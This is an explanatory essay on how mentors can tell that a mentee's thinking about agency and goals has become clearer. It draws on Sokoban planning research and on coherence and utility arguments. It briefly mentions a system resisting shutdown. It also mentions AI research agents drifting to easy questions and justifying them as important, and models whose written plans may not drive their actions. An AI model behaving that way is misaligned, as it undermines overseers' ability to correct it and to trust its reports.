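# Signs that a mentee's thinking about agency and goals has become less confused

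## What confusion about agency and goals is, and which signs mentors look for

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Part of the work is conceptual, because nobody can check whether a system has the right goals until someone has said what it means for a system to have a goal and which systems count as agents. Newcomers often learn this work from a mentor, a more experienced researcher who discusses their ideas with them over weeks or months. The mentor has to keep judging whether the mentee thinks about agents and goals more clearly than before. Usually there is no experiment to run or finished theorem to check, so the mentor relies on *signs*, which are things the mentee says or does that the mentor takes as evidence of clearer thinking.

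This improvement is called *deconfusion*. Nate Soares (2018) used the word in *2018 Update* to explain the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he then directed. He says that deconfusing a topic means making it possible to think about it "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, at ten he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were similarly confused. At twenty he was still a weaker mathematician than they were, but he no longer had this confusion because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since developed.

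Adam Shimi's *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021) defines deconfusion more exactly, as reducing a confusing idea to better-understood ideas with an application in mind. The application can be anything, even plain curiosity, but it determines which version of the idea is worth having. Someone who wants to predict whether a system will resist being switched off may need a different notion of agent from someone who is sorting types of software. Shimi also excludes confusion that a good textbook would cure. Soares's story about infinity doesn't fit this restriction well, because it is about textbooks. A mentee's progress will normally include both catching up on what others know and sorting out what nobody has yet written down properly.

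### Agents, goals, utility functions and rewards

An *agent* is roughly a system whose behaviour people can usefully explain by the goals it pursues. A *goal* is what the behaviour aims at, which may differ from the objective that shaped the system. Soares gives the example of evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans like ice cream and use birth control.

*Utility function* and *reward* are also easy to confuse with *goal*. A *utility function* assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. For a mouse in a maze, it might assign 1 to eating the cheese and 0 to everything else. *Reward* is a number used in training. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts the system to make actions that brought high reward more likely. A programmer training a simulated mouse assigns the reward, but whether the trained mouse prefers anything, and what it prefers, are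 separate questions.

The definition of an agent is rough because researchers don't agree on a better one. The textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth that Willison (2025) quotes counts anything that acts in an environment, including thermostats and countries. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires a lasting effect on the environment, adaptable goals pursued by planning several steps ahead, and a memory of the state of the world that persists between interactions. A thermostat's inability to plan is enough to rule it out under this definition, and a basic chatbot doesn't qualify either.

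Some of this is only a disagreement about a word, which a mentor can ignore, but the rest is more substantive. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal. The paper argues that applying any of these conditions requires a choice that the system doesn't dictate. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if that were its goal. More generally, if a reward function gives zero to every outcome, every course of action earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so any behaviour fits the hypothesis that the system is maximising that reward. An observer needs some extra principle to rule out such empty goals.

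Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary and acknowledge that they have no formal proof of their general claim. "Arbitrary" may be too strong, since some descriptions predict far better than others. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, likewise treats calling something an agent as a modelling choice that people make for its predictive power. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues instead that an account of agency should start from the mechanisms that produce behaviour, because anyone who infers agency from outward behaviour alone risks mistaking a good mimic for an agent.

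Researchers disagree in the same way about what *goal* means. Some infer a system's goals from its behavior, while others look for them in its internal states. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) finds problems with both approaches and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

### Six symptoms of confusion

Shimi doesn't define confusion. He lists six examples of it, and all six turn up in talk about agents.

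One kind of confusion is incoherence. On Monday a learner says, "A chess program isn't an agent, it only computes moves," and on Thursday, "It gave up the knight because it wants to win." Neither sentence is silly, but the learner is switching between two intuitions without noticing.

Another kind of confusion is having too many threads, or separate ideas about what agency is. A mentee might say, "Agency is planning, and having a boundary, and caring how things turn out, and I suppose lasting over time as well." Each idea has some merit, but the mentee can't explain how they fit together. Shimi compares this to a programmer who knows the right output for many different inputs but can only write the function as a long list of special cases. Whole disciplines can have the same problem. In *A Phylogeny of Agents*, an economist, a biologist and a cognitive scientist look at one ant colony and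 see a market, an organism and an information processor, respectively, and each has models that work.

Another form of confusion is switching meanings on oneself. Shimi names it after the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and, when criticised, retreats to a tamer one in the same words. In this case, the speakers mislead themselves. "The model wants the key" is open to this kind of switch, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows which meanings it can shift between. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to move through a small grid to a goal square, one step at a time. In one version the grid held a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that took it off the best route went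 towards the key. In another version, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3% of runs.

If "wants the key" means that the model tends to move towards keys, the counts show that it does. They don't show that something inside the model represents the key as worth having, because a model that merely expected a door somewhere might move the same way. A learner who says "wants" because of the counts, and then reasons about what the model will do in secret to get keys, has switched from the first meaning to the second without noticing. Arghal and colleagues give two general reasons for not relying on behaviour alone: a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a system with bad goals may behave well when that serves them. They therefore also trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information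 out of the model's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map of the grid along with plans several moves long. This is evidence about what is inside the model, but having a map and a plan isn't the same as wanting the key.

A learner's idea may also cover too few cases. "A goal is whatever the system moves towards" works for a mouse that heads for the cheese, but not when the cheese is removed, or when it is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard use these two cases to test a more careful definition from MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that its choices are what one would predict if it were maximising some utility function. In both cases no move is better than any other, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as one searching hard. MacDermott and colleagues have a theorem that a system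 can't be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect, which seems to deal with the missing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether it deals with the black hole depends on what exactly "affect" means.

People sometimes argue without ever finding the crux, the point on which at least one side would change its mind. Suppose one person says a thermostat is an agent and another says it just reacts. They may agree completely about how the thermostat works. If Abel and colleagues are right, they differ over a prior choice, such as what counts as adapting, and the argument can continue as long as neither names that choice.

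The last symptom is that the mentee lacks the right words. They might say, "The goal is sort of smeared across the whole network, except that 'goal' isn't really the word." Soares describes being in this state himself. He suspects that some dangers arise only once a system reasons about the real world, and he asks what that means. Perhaps it means that the system contains a little representation of reality, but then he asks why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one when a chessboard doesn't. He says that his questions are probably confused. Published definitions often don't help. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) repeats an older complaint that many definitions of an agent rely on terms such as perception, action and goal without defining them.

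### Why a mentor has to go by signs

With infinity, a teacher can compare the pupil's answers with settled mathematics. Researchers disagree about how far anything similar exists for agency. *We are confused about agency* examines the slogan in its title, which is common among researchers who study agents mathematically, and gives a probability of about 65% that "confused" is simply the wrong description. It argues that economics, statistics and learning theory already share powerful concepts of agency, and that agency may be like biological life, which has many mechanisms, some of them puzzling, and no single secret. On this view, particular confusions remain, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. A commenter answers that the standard theory, on which agents maximise expected utility, has enough anomalies to suggest that there is a better one to be found.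 The essay's advice to work on one named confusion seems right for mentoring whichever side is correct, since nobody can work on "agency" as a whole next week. But neither side claims to have a set of correct answers that a mentor could check a mentee's work against.

The usual tests of research don't fill the gap. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes how a scientific theory is judged by whether it predicts observations that nobody has yet made, and a mathematical result by whether it follows from axioms. But a proof doesn't show that the axioms describe anything real, so someone can prove a theorem about "agents" and still be confused about agents. In this field, researchers may not even be close to having a theorem. The wiki entry *Deconfusion* describes researchers who have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable but haven't yet managed to define them.

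Soares writes that observers had to discern MIRI's progress "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations. When his colleague Benya Fallenstein began the forerunner of the 2018 programme, the institute didn't know whether her intuitions would lead anywhere. About three years later, Soares could report only that nobody there expected the work to die soon, and that some hoped it might eventually help them approach the basic problems of alignment. Progress can also look smaller than it was, because clearing up a confusion tends to leave behind a statement that sounds obvious. A mentor supervising a six-month project can't wait for the field to judge the work, and has to go by what the mentee says and does in the meantime.

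### The four signs

Shimi wrote about judging ideas, and he offers no checklist for judging people. But a listener can hear his symptoms, and can also hear when they stop. Four signs follow fairly directly:

1. The mentee states a question so that a listener can tell what its possible answers are.
2. The mentee gives examples and counterexamples on demand.
3. The mentee brings up the objections to a claim before anyone else does.
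4. The mentee keeps apart subquestions that one word or sentence runs together.

A clear question helps people find the crux of a disagreement. A yes or no answer to "Is the thermostat an agent?" is not very informative. If two people ask instead whether the thermostat regulates the temperature of the room or the reading of its sensor, they can test this by moving the sensor next to a radiator. If the heating shuts off while the room is still cold, that is evidence against the claim that the thermostat aims at a warm room.

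Examples and counterexamples help when a mentee's idea covers too few cases. A mentee who proposes that a goal is what a system moves towards, and then thinks of the maze without cheese unprompted, has found a case the definition doesn't cover. Examples also help a little when a mentee has too many threads. Shimi counts a list of representative cases as a first, partial definition, and it is often easier to see what the cases have in common than what the intuitions have in common.

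Anticipating objections reduces incoherence. The learner with the chess program never considered both intuitions at once. Someone who says, "I don't count it as an agent, and yes, I do talk about it wanting to win, so here is why I think that's shorthand," has considered both, though they may still be wrong. Keeping subquestions apart stops a mentee from switching between meanings. "Wants the key" becomes one question about where the model moves and another about what its internal states represent, each with its own evidence. Separating the questions also lets a mentee with too many threads take them one at a time.

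Inadequate language fits the scheme worst, because a mentee who lacks the words can hardly state a clear question and may understand more than the signs show.

That is one reason to distinguish the sign from the understanding. The other is that a sign can appear without the understanding. A mentee who has just read Rajcic and Søgaard can give the example of the mouse without cheese, but this shows the mentor only that the mentee has read them. The mentor can't simply check the understanding directly either, because researchers dispute what would prove deconfusion even in a finished piece of work.

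Comparing two mentees also doesn't show how much either has changed. Soares compared himself at twenty with himself at ten. Comparing himself with Cantor would have taught him something about mathematical talent, but not whether he had become less confused. A mentee who trained as a mathematician may state precise questions on the first day and be no clearer about agents in June, while one from another field may improve a great deal and still sound vaguer. To see who has improved, the mentor needs something from the first week for comparison, such as each mentee's written answer to whether a thermostat has a goal.

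## Stating a clear question: does this network plan?

The first problem under "Agency" in Richard Ngo's *Alignment research exercises* is about planning in neural networks. Researchers once tested whether a network plans by giving it more time before it had to act and checking whether it did better. Ngo asks the learner to think of another test that would give evidence about how far a network is planning internally. He rates the problem two stars out of three for difficulty, though he warns that he hasn't tried to solve all of his exercises.

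A mentee might suggest trying the network on harder puzzles. A mentor can then ask what the network could be doing if it isn't planning, and whether that would fail on harder puzzles. Without an answer, the mentee doesn't know what the test would measure. Answering turns "does it plan?" into a question with identifiable answers, which is the first of the four signs.

Ngo mentions one other test. The researchers who built AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, compared the full program with its neural network alone, without the search procedure that looks ahead through possible moves. They could do this because they had written the search procedure themselves. Nobody wrote a search procedure for the network in Ngo's exercise, so there is no obvious part to leave out.

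### Giving the network more time

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained that network to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. The network passes each picture of the board through a stack of layers several times before it outputs a move, and it carries its internal activity over to the next move. The training was "model-free", meaning that the network learned from reward without being given a model of the game's rules or a procedure for looking ahead.

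Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more time. Many definitions require explicit deliberation with a model of the world, but they avoided this requirement because it might exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Their best-known network solved 99% of ordinary test levels, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% when they gave it seven boxes instead of four.

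To test the effect of time, researchers replaced the network's first moves in each level with up to ten actions that did nothing. The board stayed the same, but the network had more time to process it. Across five networks, each tested on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels, success rose by about 5%. A simpler network with a memory showed no such improvement, so memory and extra time aren't enough on their own to produce the gain.

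This is decent evidence that the network hasn't simply memorised a reaction to each kind of board, because a memorised reaction shouldn't improve while the board stays the same. But the network might have learned rules of thumb that give better results when it applies them repeatedly, without ever working out where a sequence of moves would lead. Whether that would count as planning depends on what the person asking wanted to know.

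### A question as a set of answers

In *Questions*, a handbook chapter on how logicians and linguists analyze questions, Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof distinguish the interrogative sentence, the act of asking, and the thing asked. "Does it plan?" and "Please tell me whether it plans" are different sentences that ask the same thing. Mentors more often see two people use the same sentence to ask different things.

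Charles Hamblin proposed in 1973 that the meaning of a question is the set of its possible answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a common starting point for formal theories of questions. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* contrasts theories of this kind with *partition* theories, such as the one Groenendijk and Stokhof developed in 1984. A partition divides all the ways the world could be into non-overlapping cells, exactly one of which contains the way the world actually is. A complete answer picks out that cell, and a partial answer rules out some of the others.

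The difference matters for a question like "Which boxes will the network get onto targets?" If there are four boxes, one natural set of answers is "the first box will get there", "the second box will get there" and so on. Several of these can be true at once, or none. The partition has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells, one for each possible set of boxes, from none to all four, and exactly one cell is correct.

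A mentor can therefore check whether the answers a mentee lists exclude one another and cover the possibilities. Research needs a third check that isn't part of either theory, which is whether each answer predicts something the others don't. Otherwise the question may be well formed but leave researchers with nothing to test.

The third check also catches questions that easily pass the first two but are still unclear. "Either it plans or it doesn't" gives two answers that exclude each other and cover every case, but a listener can't tell which would be true of a given network unless someone has said what counts as planning.

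Suppose the mentee offers three answers: the network has memorised reactions, it simulates future states of the board, or it uses heuristics that improve with time. These answers can overlap, since a network could react from memory on easy levels and simulate on hard ones. The mentee can fix this by asking which process accounts for most of the network's success on medium levels. The answers may also be incomplete. The network's internal activity might just take a few steps to settle after a level begins, in which case waiting would help even if the network doesn't plan. The mentee could add this as a fourth answer or explicitly include it under the third.

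The bigger problem is that simulation and improving heuristics both predict that waiting helps, so Ngo is right to ask for another test.

### Altering the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked almost exactly the mentee's question about a network of the same design: does it plan, or do complicated learned heuristics make it look as if it does? They required a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Each requirement suggested something to look for inside the network.

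They began by guessing what a plan would consist of. For each square of the board, a plan might encode whether a box will leave that square later in the level and in which direction, and likewise where the player will come from. They trained probes, the small classifiers described earlier, to read these facts from the activity at each square.

A probe may compute the information it is meant to find in the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could recover the state of the board from the network's activity, but their probes were nonlinear, so perhaps the probes had computed it. Bush and colleagues used small linear probes, with 160 parameters each, and compared them with similar probes given only the picture of the board. The probes that read the network's activity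 did far better.

The decoded arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps, the routes became better predictions of what it would eventually do. This connects the new evidence with the old, because it suggests the network used the extra time to work out its route.

The researchers then altered the plan. They designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 25 with a short and a long route for a box. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. Without edits, the network took the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction where the long route began. They counted an edit as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

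Edits to the last of the three layers succeeded in 98.8% of cases for the player's route and 80.6% for the box's route. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The box result is probably more convincing, despite its lower success rate, because random edits to the box's route hardly ever worked. The success rates of random edits to the player's route had a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so some of them must have worked quite often. The case is weaker in the first layer, where box edits succeeded only 56.2% of the time, against 31.5% for random ones.

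### What the second test adds

An example with invented numbers shows how much the mentee can learn from a test like this. Suppose the mentee initially considers the three answers equally likely and estimates how likely each result would be if each answer were true.

| Answer | At the start | Chance that extra time helps | After that result | Chance that altering the inferred plan alters the moves | After both results |
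|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised reactions | 33% | 0.1 | 6% | 0.05 | 1% |
| Simulation of future states | 33% | 0.8 | 47% | 0.8 | 88% |
| Heuristics that merely improve with time | 33% | 0.8 | 47% | 0.1 | 11% |

The mentee uses Bayes' rule. Since the answers start equally likely, the first result leaves them in the proportions 0.1 to 0.8 to 0.8. Dividing each by their total, 1.7, gives 6%, 47% and 47%. For the second result, the mentee multiplies 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8 by the likelihood of that result under each answer, getting 0.005, 0.64 and 0.08, and divides by their total, 0.725.

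The waiting test nearly eliminates memorised reactions but doesn't separate the other two answers, because its result was equally likely under both. The editing test provides almost all of the remaining evidence. If the mentee had run only that test, the probability of simulation would already have reached 84%.

The mentee can multiply the numbers only if the tests are independent given the answer. That means once the mentee assumes one answer is true, learning the first result doesn't change the estimate for the second. The tests might not be independent, because all these networks keep a spatial memory with one patch for each square, and such a memory could make waiting useful and editing effective whatever process the network runs. The second result would then be less surprising after the first, and the mentee should update less.

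The number most open to dispute is the 0.1 in the last row. It rests on the assumption that a network running on heuristics wouldn't have a route that anyone could edit. But heuristics might produce a rough route across the board, improve it a little with each pass, and output moves that follow it. Editing that route would then change the moves, just as editing the plan would in a network that simulates. If the mentee changes the 0.1 to 0.8, the two answers end up level again at about 50% each, and the experiment hasn't separated them.

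The mentee has found out that "heuristics that merely improve with time" was too vague to give a clear prediction, though the experiment itself hasn't changed. This is a good reason for a mentor to ask for estimates like these even when nobody believes the exact figures. The discussion moves from whether the network "really" plans to whether a heuristic could store a route, which someone can investigate.

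### A plan without a search

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made a distinction that the 0.1 did not show. They say that Guez and colleagues claimed the network plans but did not say precisely what this means. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as a process that generates several possible plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. A network could therefore have a plan without doing search.

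They found strong evidence of a plan. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They also tried to alter the plan on difficult standard levels, whereas Bush and colleagues had used simple levels they had designed themselves. Editing the plan changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked and didn't obviously ruin the level.

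When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan. They had edited only one square at a time, and they suggest that information left on the other squares may have contradicted the edit. The return to a better plan therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network evaluates plans.

They found very little evidence of search. They couldn't find any part of the network's activity that represented how good each plan was. The levels that needed more waiting also didn't tend to be the ones on which A\*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search.

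A second paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), complicates this. The researchers inspected the network's channels by hand. Each channel is a layer of numbers, one for each square of the board. They found that many channels record the direction in which a box or the player will leave a square, so they could read the plan without probes. When they erased what 59 of these channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried a random 37 of the 59, and the share still fell by 41.3%. This is close to the AlphaGo comparison in Ngo's exercise, except that the researchers first had to find the part they wanted to leave out.

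They could also describe how the network builds a route. It starts short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets and extends them until they meet. Obstacles put negative values on the path, which spread back along it and erase the piece that led there. When a box has two equally good routes, both appear at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. So in this case the network does hold competing plans at the same time, which a search in the earlier work had not found.

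By the 2024 definition, this is search only if the network evaluates predicted outcomes and chooses the plan with the highest value. The strength of a path does behave somewhat like a value. But the network seems to favor shorter routes mainly because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. One could call this a crude evaluation of length, or a race without evaluation. Now that researchers can see the mechanism, neither "search" nor "no search" describes it well, though the two looked like a clean pair of answers in 2024. A mentee who notices this and rewords the question has probably understood more than one who picks an answer.

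Language models raise the same problem in another form, because they often write out their plans. A written plan is evidence of planning but not proof, since a model could write one and then choose its move on other grounds. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) tests this in a game. The researchers extracted the tree of possible moves from each language model's written reasoning and fitted statistical models that use the tree to predict the language model's move. They also fitted a comparison model that ignores the tree and scores each legal move with a simple rule. They report that the language models don't act on the deeper parts of their trees.

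This doesn't mean that language models never plan. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work that found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, represents where a line of text is going and uses this to shape the words leading up to it. A mentee who asks only "do language models plan?" will find these two results contradictory. They are compatible if one is about choosing moves by looking several turns ahead and the other is about preparing the end of a line.

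### Do better questions go with better understanding?

There is some direct evidence, mostly from education, that clear questions are a sign of understanding. In their 1994 study *Question Asking During Tutoring*, Arthur Graesser and Natalie Person examined the questions of college students learning research methods and seventh-graders learning algebra. Once students had some experience of being tutored, those who asked better questions also tended to achieve more, but the number of questions they asked was unrelated to achievement. The quality of a mentee's questions may therefore be a better sign of progress than the quantity.

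However, Graesser and Person's measure of question quality differs somewhat from the one this sign requires. They treated questions about causes, goals and consequences as deeper, and they put "is it X or Y?" among the questions that need only a short answer. By that standard, "how does the network choose between two routes?" ranks above "does it simulate or use heuristics?", although the second makes its possible answers much clearer. Their result supports paying attention to the quality of questions in general, but gives less support to judging a question by how clear its possible answers are.

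Naomi Miyake and Donald Norman showed in 1979 why counting questions is misleading. They had students learn a computer text editor from either an easy manual or a harder one. Beginners asked more questions about the easy material, while students with prior training asked more about the hard material. Their paper's title, *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*, gives the explanation. If a mentee has no questions about the 2025 Sokoban paper, they may have understood all of it or almost none of it. A simple way to find out is to give them something easier and see whether they ask questions.

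Both studies covered topics with settled answers, so the researchers could tell who had learned more. Nobody can set a similar exam on agency. Extending the findings from algebra to agency seems reasonable, because in both a person needs some knowledge to see where their knowledge stops, but it is still an inference.

### When the clear question is the wrong one

A mentee can learn to produce neat answers to questions that don't matter. Adam Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* discusses this danger. Someone who formalizes an idea too early can end up with a precise version of the wrong idea, and the precision makes it harder to give up.

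Some readers who commented on Ngo's exercises had felt this themselves. One thought that *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that shaped much of the early discussion of AI risk, might have done net harm because it introduced ready-made distinctions that he then found hard to set aside. His main example was its division of superintelligence into speed, collective and quality types. Another reader wanted to protect "fragile baby ontologies" from words like "objective" and "reward" that everyone else takes for granted. These ontologies are the half-formed ways of dividing up the subject that come before good questions. The same reader admitted that working out the concepts alone is slow and brings little feedback.

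In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) studied what happens after someone receives a clear question about planning, though their subjects were AI agents. They gave several systems of agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether such networks form internal plans and how those plans guide behaviour. They withheld the results of a paper by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote, and blocked web access. Then they counted how many of that paper's 11 main findings each system recovered.

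Their own system, in which several agents choose lines of research and have to stick to them for a while, recovered 75.8% on average. The other systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% with similar experiment time. The underlying models may have seen the paper in training, but this wouldn't explain the gap, because the competing systems used largely the same models.

All the systems had the same question, so its clarity can't explain the difference. Du and Chung trace some of the failures to unsuitable early choices about what to look for inside the network, which spoiled later attempts to study the plan and alter it. They also describe a "streetlight effect", in which agents drift towards questions that are easy to investigate and then justify them as important. People do this too, so the warning is relevant to mentors, though mentees may not go wrong at the same rate as AI agents.

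A clear question that turns out to be wrong is at least easy to correct. Guez and colleagues asked about behaviour, which was arguably the wrong question for anyone who cared about what happens inside the network. But they asked it precisely enough for Bush and colleagues to say what it left open. Taufeeque and colleagues then refined the question again by separating having a plan from searching for one. If Guez and colleagues had asked in 2019 whether the network was "somehow thinking ahead", their critics would have found it much harder to say what was missing.

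This reply is good but incomplete. The Sokoban question improved because different groups took it up over six years, and a mentee with six months may never meet the person who would have corrected them. The mentor therefore has to do some of that correcting, and can use Shimi's definition, which ties every deconfusion to an application. Evidence of a plan that improves with time may be enough for someone who wants to know whether the network will cope with larger boards. But someone who worries that a trained system might weigh options its designers never intended needs to know whether it compares alternatives, which the 98.8% figure doesn't show.

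A mentor can ask what the mentee would do differently depending on the answer. If nothing would change, the question is probably the wrong one, however clear it is. The mentor can also ask what result would make the mentee drop the question. A mentee who has only learned the form of a clear question can usually say what would settle the question, but not what would show that it was badly chosen.

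## Examples and counterexamples: must a capable agent maximise utility?

New alignment researchers soon hear that a capable enough agent must act as if it were maximising a utility function, because otherwise others could exploit it. The claim is about *expected utility*, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A bet with an even chance of utility 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent should prefer it to a certain outcome with utility 4.

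A typical example is someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink they like better. If they start with tea, a trader can sell them cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, leaving them with the same drink and three pence poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. No utility function over drinks fits these preferences, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee than cocoa, and cocoa than tea.

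The money pump example is sound, but it only shows that circular preferences can cost an agent money. The general claim covers every way of failing to maximise expected utility. Two counterexamples helped researchers see how much of that claim the money pump doesn't support.

### A utility function for anything

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah starts from an agent's *policy*, a full description of what it would do after any history. He defines a utility function U(h, a), which equals 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and any other policy gets less, so the agent maximises U perfectly.

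This works for any policy. A robot whose motors twitch at random maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches. The tea drinker maximises one that gives 1 to going round in a circle and paying for it. Unlike Abel and colleagues' reward function of all zeros, Shah's function ranks the actual behaviour above every alternative.

The construction needs a small correction when a run can end early. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch twice and switch itself off at the third step, but to keep twitching if it is still on after that. Following the policy earns 3, one for each action that matches it. A robot that fails to switch off at the third step and then twitches until the tenth earns 9, so the policy does not maximise the total. The fix is to give 1 to the whole history that the policy produces and 0 to every other history. A mentee who spots this problem understands the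 example better than one who can only recite the formula.

If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, knowing that a capable agent maximises one doesn't help us predict what it will do. We could allow only utility functions over outcomes, such as which drink and how much money a person ends up with, but we would then need a further premise about what the agent cares about. Under this restriction, the tea drinker, who ends up with the same drink and less money, doesn't maximise any utility function, as intended. But neither does someone who pays for a carousel ride and gets off where they got on, even though nobody has exploited them. An agent might also care whether it lied on the way to an outcome.

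Perhaps training supplies that premise. Developers who reward results will tend to select against systems that lose resources by trading in circles. This is a plausible prediction about training, but no theorem about preferences implies it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace (2021) also argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Both could be right, because Shah denies that coherence arguments logically imply goal-directed behavior, while Grace's title asserts a pressure towards it.

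### An agent with gaps in its preferences

Even if we consider only outcomes, the argument that a capable agent must maximise expected utility depends on the claim that an agent that doesn't is liable to pursue a *dominated strategy*. Such a strategy leaves the agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Elliott Thornley (2023), posting as EJT, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows this claim to be true.

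The best-known candidate is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which proves that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but it isn't about dominated strategies. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete. *Complete* means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

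An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Thornley illustrates this with two examples. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars has no preference, but will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. This person is indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change this. In that case, they have a *preferential gap*. Completeness is not a trivial assumption, because it rules out such gaps.

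Gaps seem to make an agent exploitable. Call the egg A, the egg with a small loss A-minus, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them. So it might swap A for B and then B for A-minus, ending up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

But the agent didn't have to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule and has given up A for B will refuse A-minus and keep B, the album.

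The rule would be a poor defence if it made the agent act against its own preferences. Thornley shows that it doesn't, provided that the agent has transitive preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the rule did force the agent to act against a preference at the second choice. The agent would then have to reject one option for being worse than A and accept another that is worse still. By transitivity, both options would be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would never have given up A to choose between them.

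Some readers objected to the title because the cited results are real theorems about something one could reasonably call coherence, but this is mostly a dispute about the word "coherence". One commenter more usefully asked for a concrete example of a powerful, economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't look foolish.

In a later exchange with John Wentworth and others, Thornley gave a numerical example of an agent that scores careers for love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. The agent considers two weightings of love and money, and prefers one career to another only if the first scores at least as high under both weightings and higher under at least one.

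| Career | Love | Money | Score if love counts 0.4 and money 0.6 | Score if love counts 0.6 and money 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| A-plus | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

A-plus beats A under both weightings. B beats both under one weighting and loses to both under the other, so the agent has a preference gap between B and the other two. This example gives the commenter half of what they asked for, an agent that isn't foolish, but nobody has shown that a powerful AI system would be built this way.

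### Two people and a pizza

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences will have a reason to fill them. Wentworth had defended such preferences four years earlier and says Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise.

One example models an agent with gaps in its preferences as two people sharing a pizza, each of whom can veto a change of topping. John's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 2, 3 and 1, and David's are 1, 2 and 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. But John vetoes any swap to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap away from it, so the pair has no preference between anchovy and either other topping. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to treat each gap as a tie. Mushroom and pepperoni would then both equal anchovy, and so equal each other, even though the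 pair prefers pepperoni.

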